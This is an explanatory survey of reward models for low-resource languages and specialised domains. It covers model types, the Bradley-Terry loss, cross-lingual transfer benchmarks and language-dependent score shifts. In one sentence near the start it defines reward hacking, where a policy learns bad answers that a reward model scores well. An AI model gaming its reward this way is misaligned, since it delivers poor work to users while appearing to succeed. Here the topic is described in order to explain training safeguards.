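# Adapting reward models to low-resource languages and specialised domains with small datasets

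## Reward models and what adapting one involves

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt as a stand-in for human preference. Developers of large language models use one when asking people about every answer would take too long. Most reward models learn from general data, mainly in English. That is a problem for a developer who needs to judge answers in Amharic, or answers about cardiology, and has only a small set of labelled examples (a targeted dataset) from that language or field. Amharic is a low-resource language, meaning one with little text or annotation for training models. A reward model for all kinds of prompts is called a generalist, and one trained or adapted for a single language or domain is called a specialist.

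Reward models are mainly used to train language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then sample two answers from it for each of many prompts, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Last, they adjust the language model, now called the "policy", so that its answers earn high rewards, minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those people compared. On other answers, the policy can learn to produce bad ones that score well, a failure known as reward hacking.

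A reward model can also improve answers without retraining the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. Developers also use the scores to filter training data, keeping only the better answers. Some tasks can use a rule instead of a reward model, such as a program that checks the final number in a maths problem or runs tests on code. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. Judging medical advice or a story in Swahili plainly involves such preferences.

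### Three types of reward model

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, a test of reward models in 23 languages, distinguish classifiers, judges and implicit reward models.

A classifier reward model gives each answer a single numerical score. Developers build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that computes the score from the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Scoring is fast but produces no explanation.

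A judge, also called a "generative reward model" or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that evaluates answers by writing a verdict. Any capable chat model can act as a judge with a suitable prompt, though developers also train judges specially. Some write only the letter of the better answer, while others reason at length first. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says that judges show their reasoning and generalise better to unfamiliar data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, cites better generalisation as the reason for training a 235-billion-parameter judge to supply rewards. However, the 8-billion-parameter classifier that Liu and colleagues built on a Qwen3 model averaged 79.3 across seven general benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges (both models are now old).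 Judges are also slower and more expensive to run than classifiers.

The implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy straight on human choices, with no separate reward model. The trained policy nonetheless defines a reward for any answer:

reward = β × ln(probability of the answer after training ÷ probability before training)

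Here β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift. With β at 0.1, an answer that training made 20 times more likely has a reward of about 0.30, and one that training made half as likely has a reward of about −0.07.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and pairwise accuracy

Classifiers and DPO-trained models usually learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The standard training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and then penalises the model according to how low that probability is:

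P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(chosen score − rejected score))

loss = −ln P

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, P is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, P would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, and a pair in the wrong order affects the adjustment more than a pair in the right order.

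The training loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same loss as any other pair in which the preferred answer scores 0.8 higher. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. So if an answer to an Arabic prompt scores 1.2 and an answer to an English prompt scores 0.9, the Arabic answer is not necessarily better. Filtering a multilingual dataset with a single cut-off score assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, which the loss does not enforce.

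The usual measure for all three types is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a success, so guessing gives 50%. The highest accuracy achievable in practice is often well below 100% because people disagree. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF, an early and much-used English dataset. An accuracy of 60% is therefore close to human consistency on HH-RLHF, but would be poor on pairs where one answer is factually wrong.

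Pairwise accuracy also ignores margins, so a pair scored 1.2 to 0.4 counts the same as one scored 0.41 to 0.40. It is measured on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing with and without written reasoning. The judges with reasoning were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but those without it produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A larger judge model rated the policies, so the result does not directly measure human taste, but it is reason enough not to evaluate a reward model by accuracy alone.

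### Why target data are scarce

A preference pair needs two answers to the same prompt and a person qualified to choose between them. Most literate adults can do this for everyday English chat, but specialist data needs more qualified annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required a relevant degree for science, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the multilingual part. They sought three to five independent judgments per sample. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions produced 40,476 samples, 8,063 of them multilingual. The multilingual samples cover 13 widely used languages, but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Chinese makes up 30% of them and Indonesian 2.1%, or about 170 samples.

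Finding suitable annotators may be harder than paying them. At an illustrative price of one dollar per label, labelling 10,000 pairs once each would cost $10,000. Specialists presumably charge more, and someone has to find them first. *Relic* (2025), a study of Indian languages, calls the cost of enough good preference data in low-resource languages prohibitive. Even Indonesian, which has a very large number of speakers, is hard to cover well. *IndoPref* (2025), a human-labelled Indonesian dataset, lists among its limitations a small number of annotators from a narrow demographic range.

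Producing the answers also takes effort, because a reward model learns little from a pair in which one answer is obviously bad. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes prompting a stronger model to write deliberately bad answers, for instance by giving it a slightly off-topic prompt, because the answers in a pair would otherwise be too easy to tell apart. In a language that few models write well, even getting two competent answers that differ in quality takes work.

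Adaptation methods differ greatly in how many examples they need. *Relic* places a few in the prompt, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a handful to steer a model's internal activations without further training. Galatolo and Beloucif use up to 500 labelled pairs to fit a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, and then use the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs. *GRAM* (2025) adapts a general reward model with 1,000 to 3,000 labels. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a specialist reward model on 10,000 examples labelled by a stronger model.

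The smallest datasets used to train general-purpose reward models are about as large as the largest ones these methods use. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses 82,000 pairs. The WorldPM models learned from 15 million pairs of forum posts, and Skywork-Reward-V2 from 26 million pairs, which its developers selected from a pool of 40 million. That is 2,600 times the size of a 10,000-pair dataset. The raw counts somewhat overstate the general-purpose models' advantage, because most of those millions of labels come from forum votes or machines, which are a different kind of evidence from a few hundred careful judgments by native speakers.

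### Three questions about transfer

Asking whether a generalist reward model "transfers" to a new language or field combines three questions, each of which needs its own experiment: whether the model works without adaptation, whether it is a good starting point for adaptation, and whether a specialist model built from scratch beats it.

Zero-shot transfer means using a reward model in a language or domain for which it had no preference data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies this condition strictly, allowing no target examples to be used to train the model, generate its labels or tune its scoring layer. Transfer has to be tested on target pairs, because a good result on held-out pairs from the original domain shows only that the model learned the preferences it was trained on.

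A generalist reward model may rank answers badly in a new field and still be the best one to fine-tune, so it should be judged as a starting point by its results after adaptation. The right experiment fine-tunes two models on the same targeted dataset, one with general preference training and one without. Wang and colleagues did this in *WorldPM* with datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Prior training on forum votes improved results by more than 5% on many subtasks, and the gains were larger with less data, exceeding 10% on some subtasks. *GRAM* reports a similar benefit, with 3,000 summarisation labels producing a reward model about as accurate as one trained on 92,000.

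Earlier preference training can also do harm. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many cultural backgrounds. In a pretrained language model, the average activations for chosen and rejected answers differed clearly. In the version already aligned to mainstream preferences, this difference was smaller or absent. These were chat models rather than dedicated reward models, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more general training always produces a better base.

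A specialist "built from scratch" starts from an ordinary language model without general preference training; nobody starts from random weights with 10,000 pairs. A fair comparison would be with a generalist that has had the same targeted data. Zhou and colleagues instead compare their Arabic specialist with unadapted generalists trained on between 70,000 and 40 million samples. A win in that comparison shows that targeted data help, but not whether one of those generalists would have done better still with the same 10,000 examples.

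### New wording and new standards

Translating an answer leaves its merits mostly unchanged, but moving to a new domain can change what counts as a good answer. For example, raters may prefer a warm, thorough reply in general chat but rank such a reply lower in medicine because it gets one dose wrong.

Razin and colleagues tested both kinds of shift on classifiers and implicit reward models built from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They changed the wording in chat by paraphrasing the test answers or translating them into French or Spanish. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

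| Training data | Test pairs | Classifier | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A classifier computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the text. If the model represents a Spanish sentence much as it does the English one, the two get similar scores. How well a classifier transfers to another language therefore depends on how well the underlying model already represents that language, so French and Spanish are close to a best case, unlike Amharic. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular words, so new words can distort it even when the meaning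 is the same.

The contrast is starkest in the last row, where classifiers that were almost perfect on maths did no better than guessing on chat and code. Yet narrow training data do not always have this effect. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained one model on votes from all of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and another on votes from its mathematics board alone. The two models performed similarly on general benchmarks (84.4 and 83.3 on RewardBench, a standard English test), probably because forum voters reward clarity and completeness as well as correctness, and those qualities matter elsewhere too. If so, the criteria used to label the data matter more than the topic.

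Speakers of another language may also want a different answer from the one that English-speaking annotators chose because, as Galatolo and Beloucif stress, communities differ in what they regard as helpful or appropriate.

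## How well reward models trained mostly on English rank answers in other languages

A reward model trained only on English preference pairs can often rank answers in Korean or Arabic too, because it is built on a language model that was pretrained on text in those languages. Pretraining on many languages tends to give a sentence and its translation similar internal representations, which helps a classifier score them alike. A language model used as a judge benefits in a similar way, since it can apply standards learned in English to text in other languages.

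Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, looked for signs of knowledge shared across languages in token embeddings, the vectors that a language model stores for each word or word fragment. In two small models pretrained mainly on English, vector lengths were distributed very differently for Korean and Chinese tokens than for English ones. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which were pretrained on many languages, the distributions were similar. This fits the view that transfer depends on how much text in a language the base model was trained on, but the evidence is indirect because two vectors can have the same length and unrelated meanings.

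### English pairs compared with translated pairs

*Reuse Your Rewards*, another 2024 paper, had already used a reward model from one language to align a model in another. Hong and colleagues asked whether translating the English preference data before training would work better. They machine-translated 86,000 English pairs from five public datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained a separate classifier on each version, and tested it on translations of RewardBench. The table compares the English-trained classifier with the one trained on translations into the test language.

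| Test language | Llama 3B, translated pairs | Llama 3B, English pairs | Qwen 3B, translated pairs | Qwen 3B, English pairs | Qwen 7B, translated pairs | Qwen 7B, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
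| English | – | 90.0% | – | 86.8% | – | 89.9% |

With 3-billion-parameter models, classifiers trained on English pairs scored higher than the alternative in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. But the bottom row shows that these classifiers still scored 8 to 20 points lower in other languages than in English, with the largest drops in Korean and Chinese.

The comparison is also between original text and machine translation, so it shows that a developer who has only English pairs gains little by translating them. It does not show that English preferences are better than preferences collected from Korean speakers about Korean answers. Some of the translated data may even have done harm. The Llama classifier trained on Chinese translations scored 52.6% on Chinese reasoning pairs, barely above guessing, but 86.6% on the English versions. The Chinese test pairs can't fully explain the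 low score, because the English-trained classifier scored 79.3% on them. Perhaps the translated training pairs contained misleading cues that appear only in Chinese text. On chat pairs, however, the Chinese-trained classifier scored 14 points higher than the English-trained one.

Hong and colleagues explain the English advantage by how much each training set disturbs the base model. They fed each classifier the same passage in five languages and stacked the five resulting vectors into a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread out in different directions, and took the share of the largest:

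share = largest singular value ÷ sum of all five

The share is 1 if the five vectors all point the same way, and 0.2 if they have equal length and are at right angles to each other. English training left the share closest to that of the original model, while Korean training raised it most, making the model's representations of the five languages more alike. On this account, similar representations help transfer only up to a point, because training that reduces the differences between languages also removes information that the classifier needs. The evidence is a correlation across a few training languages, and Hong and colleagues did not intervene on the representations to test the cause.

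They conclude that English is a common language for reward modelling, but their own results with 7-billion-parameter models weaken the claim. At that size, the English advantage shrinks to about a point and reverses in Spanish. The classifier trained on Spanish translations also did slightly better than the English one on Italian, Korean and Chinese, averaging 75.6% against 74.7%. These differences are too small to make Spanish the better choice, but they leave little reason to think English is special once the base model is good enough.

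Transfer looks weaker when the labels come from noisy human votes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English forum preferences in three subject areas and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 68%, compared with 51% to 60% for the base model. Training on English preferences did not improve accuracy on science questions in Korean.

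### The drop from English in 2024

Gureja and colleagues measured the loss across a much wider range of reward models. To build M-RewardBench, they used Google Translate to turn 2,870 RewardBench pairs into 23 language versions (22 languages, with Chinese in two scripts). People then checked the translations and removed prompts that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". That is how Gureja and colleagues describe the process, although *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the benchmark as fully professionally translated. Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which answer was better. The speakers initially agreed with the English labels on 80% to 87% of the sampled pairs. After filtering and correction, agreement was 94% to 98%.

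Judges lost 3% on average relative to English, while classifiers and implicit reward models both lost more than 8%. The worst judge lost 6%, and the worst models of the other two types lost more than 13%. The ten best models lost the most on average in chat (6.2 points) and the least in reasoning (2.3 points). This may be because translation preserves the correctness of a proof or program better than the qualities people like in conversation.

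However, the chat figure comes almost entirely from three models. Two classifiers lost 21 and 10 points and one implicit reward model lost 20, while the seven judges lost fewer than 2 on average. The judges lost more, about 6 points, on "Chat-Hard", a set of pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately tempting.

Scores varied more across languages for the two best classifiers than for GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in the test, which stayed between 81.9% in Persian and 85.2% in French. The best classifier averaged 76.2% but scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. The next best averaged 70.5% but scored 75.5% in Portuguese and 60.5% in Greek. These averages would have misled a developer using the first classifier in Hebrew or the second in Greek.

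A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages but make different mistakes in each. Gureja and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model's choice in another language matched its choice in English. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B overall, but Llama's choices were more consistent across languages.

### Newer models on the same test

Those results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested more recent models on M-RewardBench for *CROCO*, a study of multilingual training. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier, which is built on Qwen3 and had English-only preference training, scored 88.2% across the 23 language versions, compared with 76.2% for the best classifier in 2024 and 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo.

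That is a large improvement without any non-English preference labels. It came with both a stronger multilingual base model and far more English preference data, so we cannot tell from the scores how much each contributed. The 2024 finding that classifiers transfer much worse than judges no longer holds for every classifier.

A smaller difference between languages remains. The classifier scores Zhang and colleagues list for German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese average 90.7%, and the overall average implies about 87% for the remaining languages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 chat model they used as a judge, averaged 90.8% overall, with hardly any difference between the six European languages and the rest. Not every recent model scored this well. Magistral-Small-2509, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, scored 78.9%.

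### English-only and multilingual training for judges

A good chat model can already judge in many languages, which raises the question of whether extra judge training should be multilingual. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest comparison of multilingual and English-only judge training. They trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, starting from Qwen3 models of three sizes. They also tested R3, an earlier family of judges from some of the same researchers, which used the same base models but only English training data. The gaps below are calculated from unrounded scores.

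| Judge | Training data | M-RewardBench | English RewardBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No judge training | 84.5% | 88.0% | 3.5 |
| R3, 4B | 14,000 English examples | 84.6% | 87.5% | 2.9 |
| mR3, 4B | 100,000 multilingual examples | 87.6% | 89.7% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | No judge training | 86.6% | 88.8% | 2.2 |
| R3, 8B | 14,000 English examples | 85.9% | 88.8% | 2.9 |
| mR3, 8B | 100,000 multilingual examples | 88.4% | 90.5% | 2.1 |
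| Qwen3-14B | No judge training | 88.5% | 89.7% | 1.3 |
| R3, 14B | 4,000 English examples | 88.1% | 91.0% | 2.9 |
| mR3, 14B | 100,000 multilingual examples | 89.2% | 90.8% | 1.6 |

At 14 billion parameters, English-only training raised the judge's English score by 1.3 points and lowered its multilingual score by 0.4, which more than doubled the gap between the two. A developer who checked only the English score would have missed that the judge got no better, and perhaps slightly worse, in other languages.

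This pattern rests on a single model. The two smaller R3 judges, trained on 14,000 examples each, did not improve in English either, so they had no gain to transfer. The 14B model's gain is modest for a test of about 3,000 pairs, where sampling error is around half a point for a score near 90%. Across the three sizes, narrow English judge training had little effect on performance in other languages, good or bad. Most of these judges' multilingual ability came from the base model.

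A classifier's scoring layer starts out untrained, so the model can learn a great deal from English preference pairs that carries over to other languages. A chat model such as Qwen3-14B can already compare answers when prompted, so it has less to learn from additional English examples.

Anugraha and colleagues attribute mR3's better results to multilingual supervision. The comparison with R3 cannot establish that, because mR3 also had 7 to 25 times as many examples, from different sources. A fairer test would compare mR3 with a judge trained on 100,000 English examples selected in the same way. Compared with its base model, the 4-billion-parameter mR3 gained 3.1 points across languages and 1.7 in English, which narrowed the gap between the two. The 14-billion-parameter version gained 0.7 and 1.1, so the gap grew slightly. Multilingual training seems to help most where the base model is weakest.

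At 14 billion parameters, the gain was larger on MM-Eval, where mR3 improved from 84.3% to 86.1% and R3 scored 84.0%. MM-Eval covers 18 languages, and *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes it from translated tests because it prioritises native-speaker data.

### How mR3's training data was made

Anugraha and colleagues started with more than 3 million examples from six public datasets covering human preferences, safety, general knowledge, maths and code. Where an example had no scoring criteria, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then produced the reasoning and verdict that the judge would learn to imitate. It did this three times for each example:

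- with instructions and reasoning in English;
- with instructions in the example's own language and reasoning in English;
- with both in the example's own language.

The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They then removed examples that were too easy, which they defined as those the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved in all five attempts. That left 441,199, from which they selected 100,000, favouring the harder ones. They trained the judges on these from easiest to hardest, which had worked better on validation data than random or English-first orders.

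The training examples cover 72 languages, but very unevenly. Anugraha and colleagues sort them by a standard scale of language resources, from class 0 (almost no data) to class 5 (the most). About 95% of the examples are in the 26 languages of classes 4 and 5. The 21 languages in classes 0 to 2 have 33 examples between them, so most have only one or two. Any ability mR3 has in those languages is still transferred from languages with more data. The filtering may have contributed to the imbalance, because it kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B could reason correctly in that example's language.

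### The language of instructions and reasoning

A multilingual judge can read its instructions in one language, the answers in another, and reason in either. Anugraha and colleagues compared the options on the same examples, using three versions of mR3's data. English instructions with English reasoning gave the highest accuracy at every model size. Instructions in the answer's language with English reasoning were slightly less accurate, and using that language for both was the least accurate.

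Training narrowed these differences. Accuracy improved most in the all-target-language setting, where the trained models did better than the original Qwen3 models had with everything in English. Anugraha and colleagues suggest that accuracy is still higher in English because the base models reason better in it. If so, the gap should shrink as models get better at reasoning in other languages.

Readability matters as well as accuracy when choosing the language a judge reasons in, since a Swahili speaker may want to check the reasoning. Anugraha and colleagues asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate reasoning written in their own language on a scale from 1 to 3. The trained 14B judge averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for Qwen3-14B. Several raters said they preferred reasoning in their own language over English. A team could reasonably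 have the judge reason in English when producing scores automatically and in the local language when people will review the verdicts.

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) also uses English versions of the prompts, pairing them with foreign-language answers so that the inputs stay close to what the English reward model can handle. It also considers translating the answers into English before scoring them. This lets an English-only reward model score the text, but any error or loss of tone in the translation then affects the score.

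In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), taking a vote among a judge's verdicts on different language versions gave unstable results, and on two of the tests it was substantially less accurate than the original judge. Training the judge to give consistent verdicts across translations worked better, improving both accuracy and consistency in several model families. The best prompt also varies from judge to judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before deployment, which would also apply to the rule about writing instructions in English.

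### Answers about images in 25 languages

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to questions about images. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, covers the M-RewardBench languages plus English, Bengali and Kazakh, the last of which they class as low-resource. They used Gemini-3-Pro to translate the questions and answers, and a person inspected samples with low automatic quality scores. The table shows accuracy for some of the 22 judges on the main set of 31,000 pairs.

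| Judge | Average, 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.1% | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 56.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 40.2% | 37.9% |

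GPT-5, a 2025 model, performed almost equally well in all 25 languages. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly as consistent, except in Kazakh, where it dropped by more than 7 points. GPT-5 still made many errors on open-ended instructions, where it chose correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 88% on maths.

In Laskar and colleagues' results, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Claude-4.5-Haiku were about as weak in English as in other languages. This suggests that their poor scores reflect general weakness rather than the multilingual collapse that the researchers describe in some cheaper models. (A score can fall below 50% because the researchers counted unparseable verdicts as wrong.) Gemma-3-27B is a better example of a language problem, because its score fell 10 points from English to Kazakh.

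The order of the answers can affect accuracy more than the language does. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy changed by 36 points on average when the researchers swapped the two answers, while its best and worst languages were 7 points apart. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy changed by about 2.5 points with the same swap.

Laskar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 100,000 translated pairs from a separate benchmark, teaching it to output the verdict without reasoning. Its accuracy rose to about 72%, which is 14 points higher than when the original model was prompted for a verdict alone and 10 points higher than when it was prompted to give reasons. The fine-tuned model also beat the model four times its size that had not been fine-tuned. The training set has 25 language versions of each pair, so it contains only about 4,000 distinct English pairs, a realistic number for a small project.

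The gain shows that translated pairs can improve a weak judge, but the translation itself may not be responsible. Laskar and colleagues did not report a version fine-tuned on the 4,000 English pairs alone. Much of the improvement could come from learning the task, in which case fine-tuning on the English pairs might have produced most of it.

In their last check, they retranslated the test with two weaker Gemini models and ran the Qwen judges again. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, and then to 58.1% with the weakest translator, although the ranking of the judges stayed the same. Gureja and colleagues had seen a smaller effect, with scores 1% to 3% higher on Google's translations than on those from an open translation model. Translation errors can therefore account for a good deal of a reported drop from English on translated pairs, and may partly explain a low score in one language.

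Kazakh is also about the lowest-resource language in these tests. Every language in M-RewardBench is in class 3 or above on the resource scale. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used multilingual judges and found only 8 in which low-resource languages made up at least half of those tested. Six of the 8 concentrated on South Asian languages. A reward model could therefore have a high average over 23 or 25 languages and still fail outright in languages such as Bodo and Santali, which have far less text for a base model to learn from.

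## What accuracy on translated test pairs does not show

Developers use reward models to filter data in many languages at once, and they apply them to questions that an English speaker would never have asked. High accuracy on translated pairs is weak evidence that a model will do either well, because it only measures how often the model puts the two responses in a pair in the right order.

### The same answer scores higher in some languages

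*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, a paper from a group at the University of Cambridge, compares the scores given to the same rejected answers in 23 languages. The answers came from RewardBench and their translations from M-RewardBench. Four classifiers and four judges scored each answer on its own. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The classifiers have no common scale, so the researchers standardised their scores. English then had the lowest average (−0.54) and Greek the highest (0.54).

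Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. Across the 23 languages, the classifiers' average scores had a rank correlation of −0.81 with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The researchers class all 23 languages as mid- or high-resource, so it is unclear whether the trend extends to a low-resource language like Amharic.

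On safety prompts, a Skywork classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But a single cut-off, set at the median so that about half of all answers would pass, let through 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One prompt was the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both languages, the classifier correctly scored the chosen answer, which challenges the premise, above the rejected answer, which accepts it. Yet the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English, where the filter removed it, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passed.

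Pairwise accuracy cannot detect this shift in scores between languages because it only compares two answers in the same language. Suppose the chosen answer scored 2 points more than the rejected one in each language, at −2.51 in English and 5.57 in Ukrainian. Both pairs would be in the right order, but a cut-off of zero would remove both English answers and keep both Ukrainian ones. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so training does not remove the shift either.

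The researchers scored only rejected answers, so there is another possible explanation. A classifier that is worse at telling good answers from bad ones in Ukrainian would give both kinds middling scores, so rejected answers would score higher than in English and chosen answers lower. The fall in accuracy from 93% to 87% is consistent with this. Scoring the chosen answers too would help distinguish the explanations, because a general upward shift would raise their scores as well. Either way, someone running a filter has the same problem, because more of the worse answers get through.

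More recent judges have the same problem. With a single cut-off, the share of answers accepted differed between languages by 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B.

Setting a separate cut-off for each language reduced the differences in acceptance by 60.9% on average. Some differences remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others and the scores of individual answers shift by different amounts. Separate cut-offs also require software to identify the language first, which is unreliable when a text mixes languages. Best-of-N selection avoids most of these problems as long as all N answers are in the same language, since only their order matters.

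### What uncertainty explains

Oddly, scores are higher in languages in which the models are weaker. The Cambridge group suspected that a model that has not learned well what good Ukrainian looks like scores Ukrainian answers more leniently. To test this, they used the language model underlying each classifier to measure how improbable each answer was. Each word fragment adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the total, so a fragment with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The content is the same in every language, so a higher total should mean that the language is less familiar to the model.

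The languages with the highest totals got the highest scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Other measures of uncertainty also rose with the scores. Disagreement among five verdicts sampled from the same judge correlated with that judge's scores across languages at 0.65 for one judge and 0.68 for another.

They then modelled each score as a sum:

score = content + β × uncertainty + language baseline + noise

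Adding the language baseline to an equation that already included uncertainty improved the predictions for all four classifiers, so uncertainty alone does not explain the variation. Language explained more of the variation than uncertainty did for the Skywork classifier in the Ukrainian example, but less for a classifier built on Qwen2.

Comparisons within a single language are stronger evidence against the hypothesis that uncertainty itself raises scores. If it did, the less predictable of two English answers should tend to score higher. On chat prompts, however, less predictable answers mostly scored lower. Uncertainty therefore helps to predict which languages get high scores, but it does not seem to raise the score of an individual answer. Part of the correlation could come from length, because models split text in unfamiliar languages into more fragments and each fragment adds to the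 total uncertainty. The researchers used the total because the average per fragment barely varied between languages.

### A test written in Indonesian

Translated test pairs keep the topics of the English prompts and the preferences of whoever compared the English answers. A reward model could do well on these pairs and still misjudge what Indonesian users want. *IndoPref* avoids this problem by using 522 prompts from native speakers. Five language models answered each prompt. Two groups of Indonesian annotators rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite, which produced 4,099 preference pairs.

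The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the preferred answer in 74.3% of pairs, averaged over ten categories. The 14-billion-parameter R3 judge scored 71.9%, compared with 88.1% on M-RewardBench. A Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier scored 71.7%.

Judging by the results in each category, the move from translated English to real Indonesian does not explain R3's 16-point drop very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82% on creative writing and 83% on open questions, where Indonesian culture should matter most, but 69% on code, where it should hardly matter. Its lowest score was 58%, on translation, which may reflect a real weakness in Indonesian, since judging a translation takes a fine command of the language.

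The two answers in an *IndoPref* pair are probably closer in quality than those in a RewardBench pair. Many RewardBench pairs contrast a correct answer with one that has a known fault, such as a bug in a program. In *IndoPref*, both answers are ordinary attempts by models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and people may only slightly prefer one to the other.

Disagreement among annotators could also lower scores. *IndoPref* reports very high agreement between its two groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.) But these figures measure agreement on ratings, and two groups can both give a pair of answers 5 out of 5 for relevance and still differ over which they prefer. Testing the same five models on English data annotated in the same way would show how much of the drop is due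 to Indonesian, but *IndoPref* does not include this comparison.

### A Chinese test and a reward model trained to match it

The evidence for Chinese also includes a reward model that does much better than the generalists. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built the CheemsBench test from 1,146 prompts in public Chinese datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. They collected five answers to each prompt, and annotators compared them in five overlapping groups of three. Where the comparisons contradicted each other, an algorithm treated the answers involved as tied, which removes some of the pairs people could not agree on.

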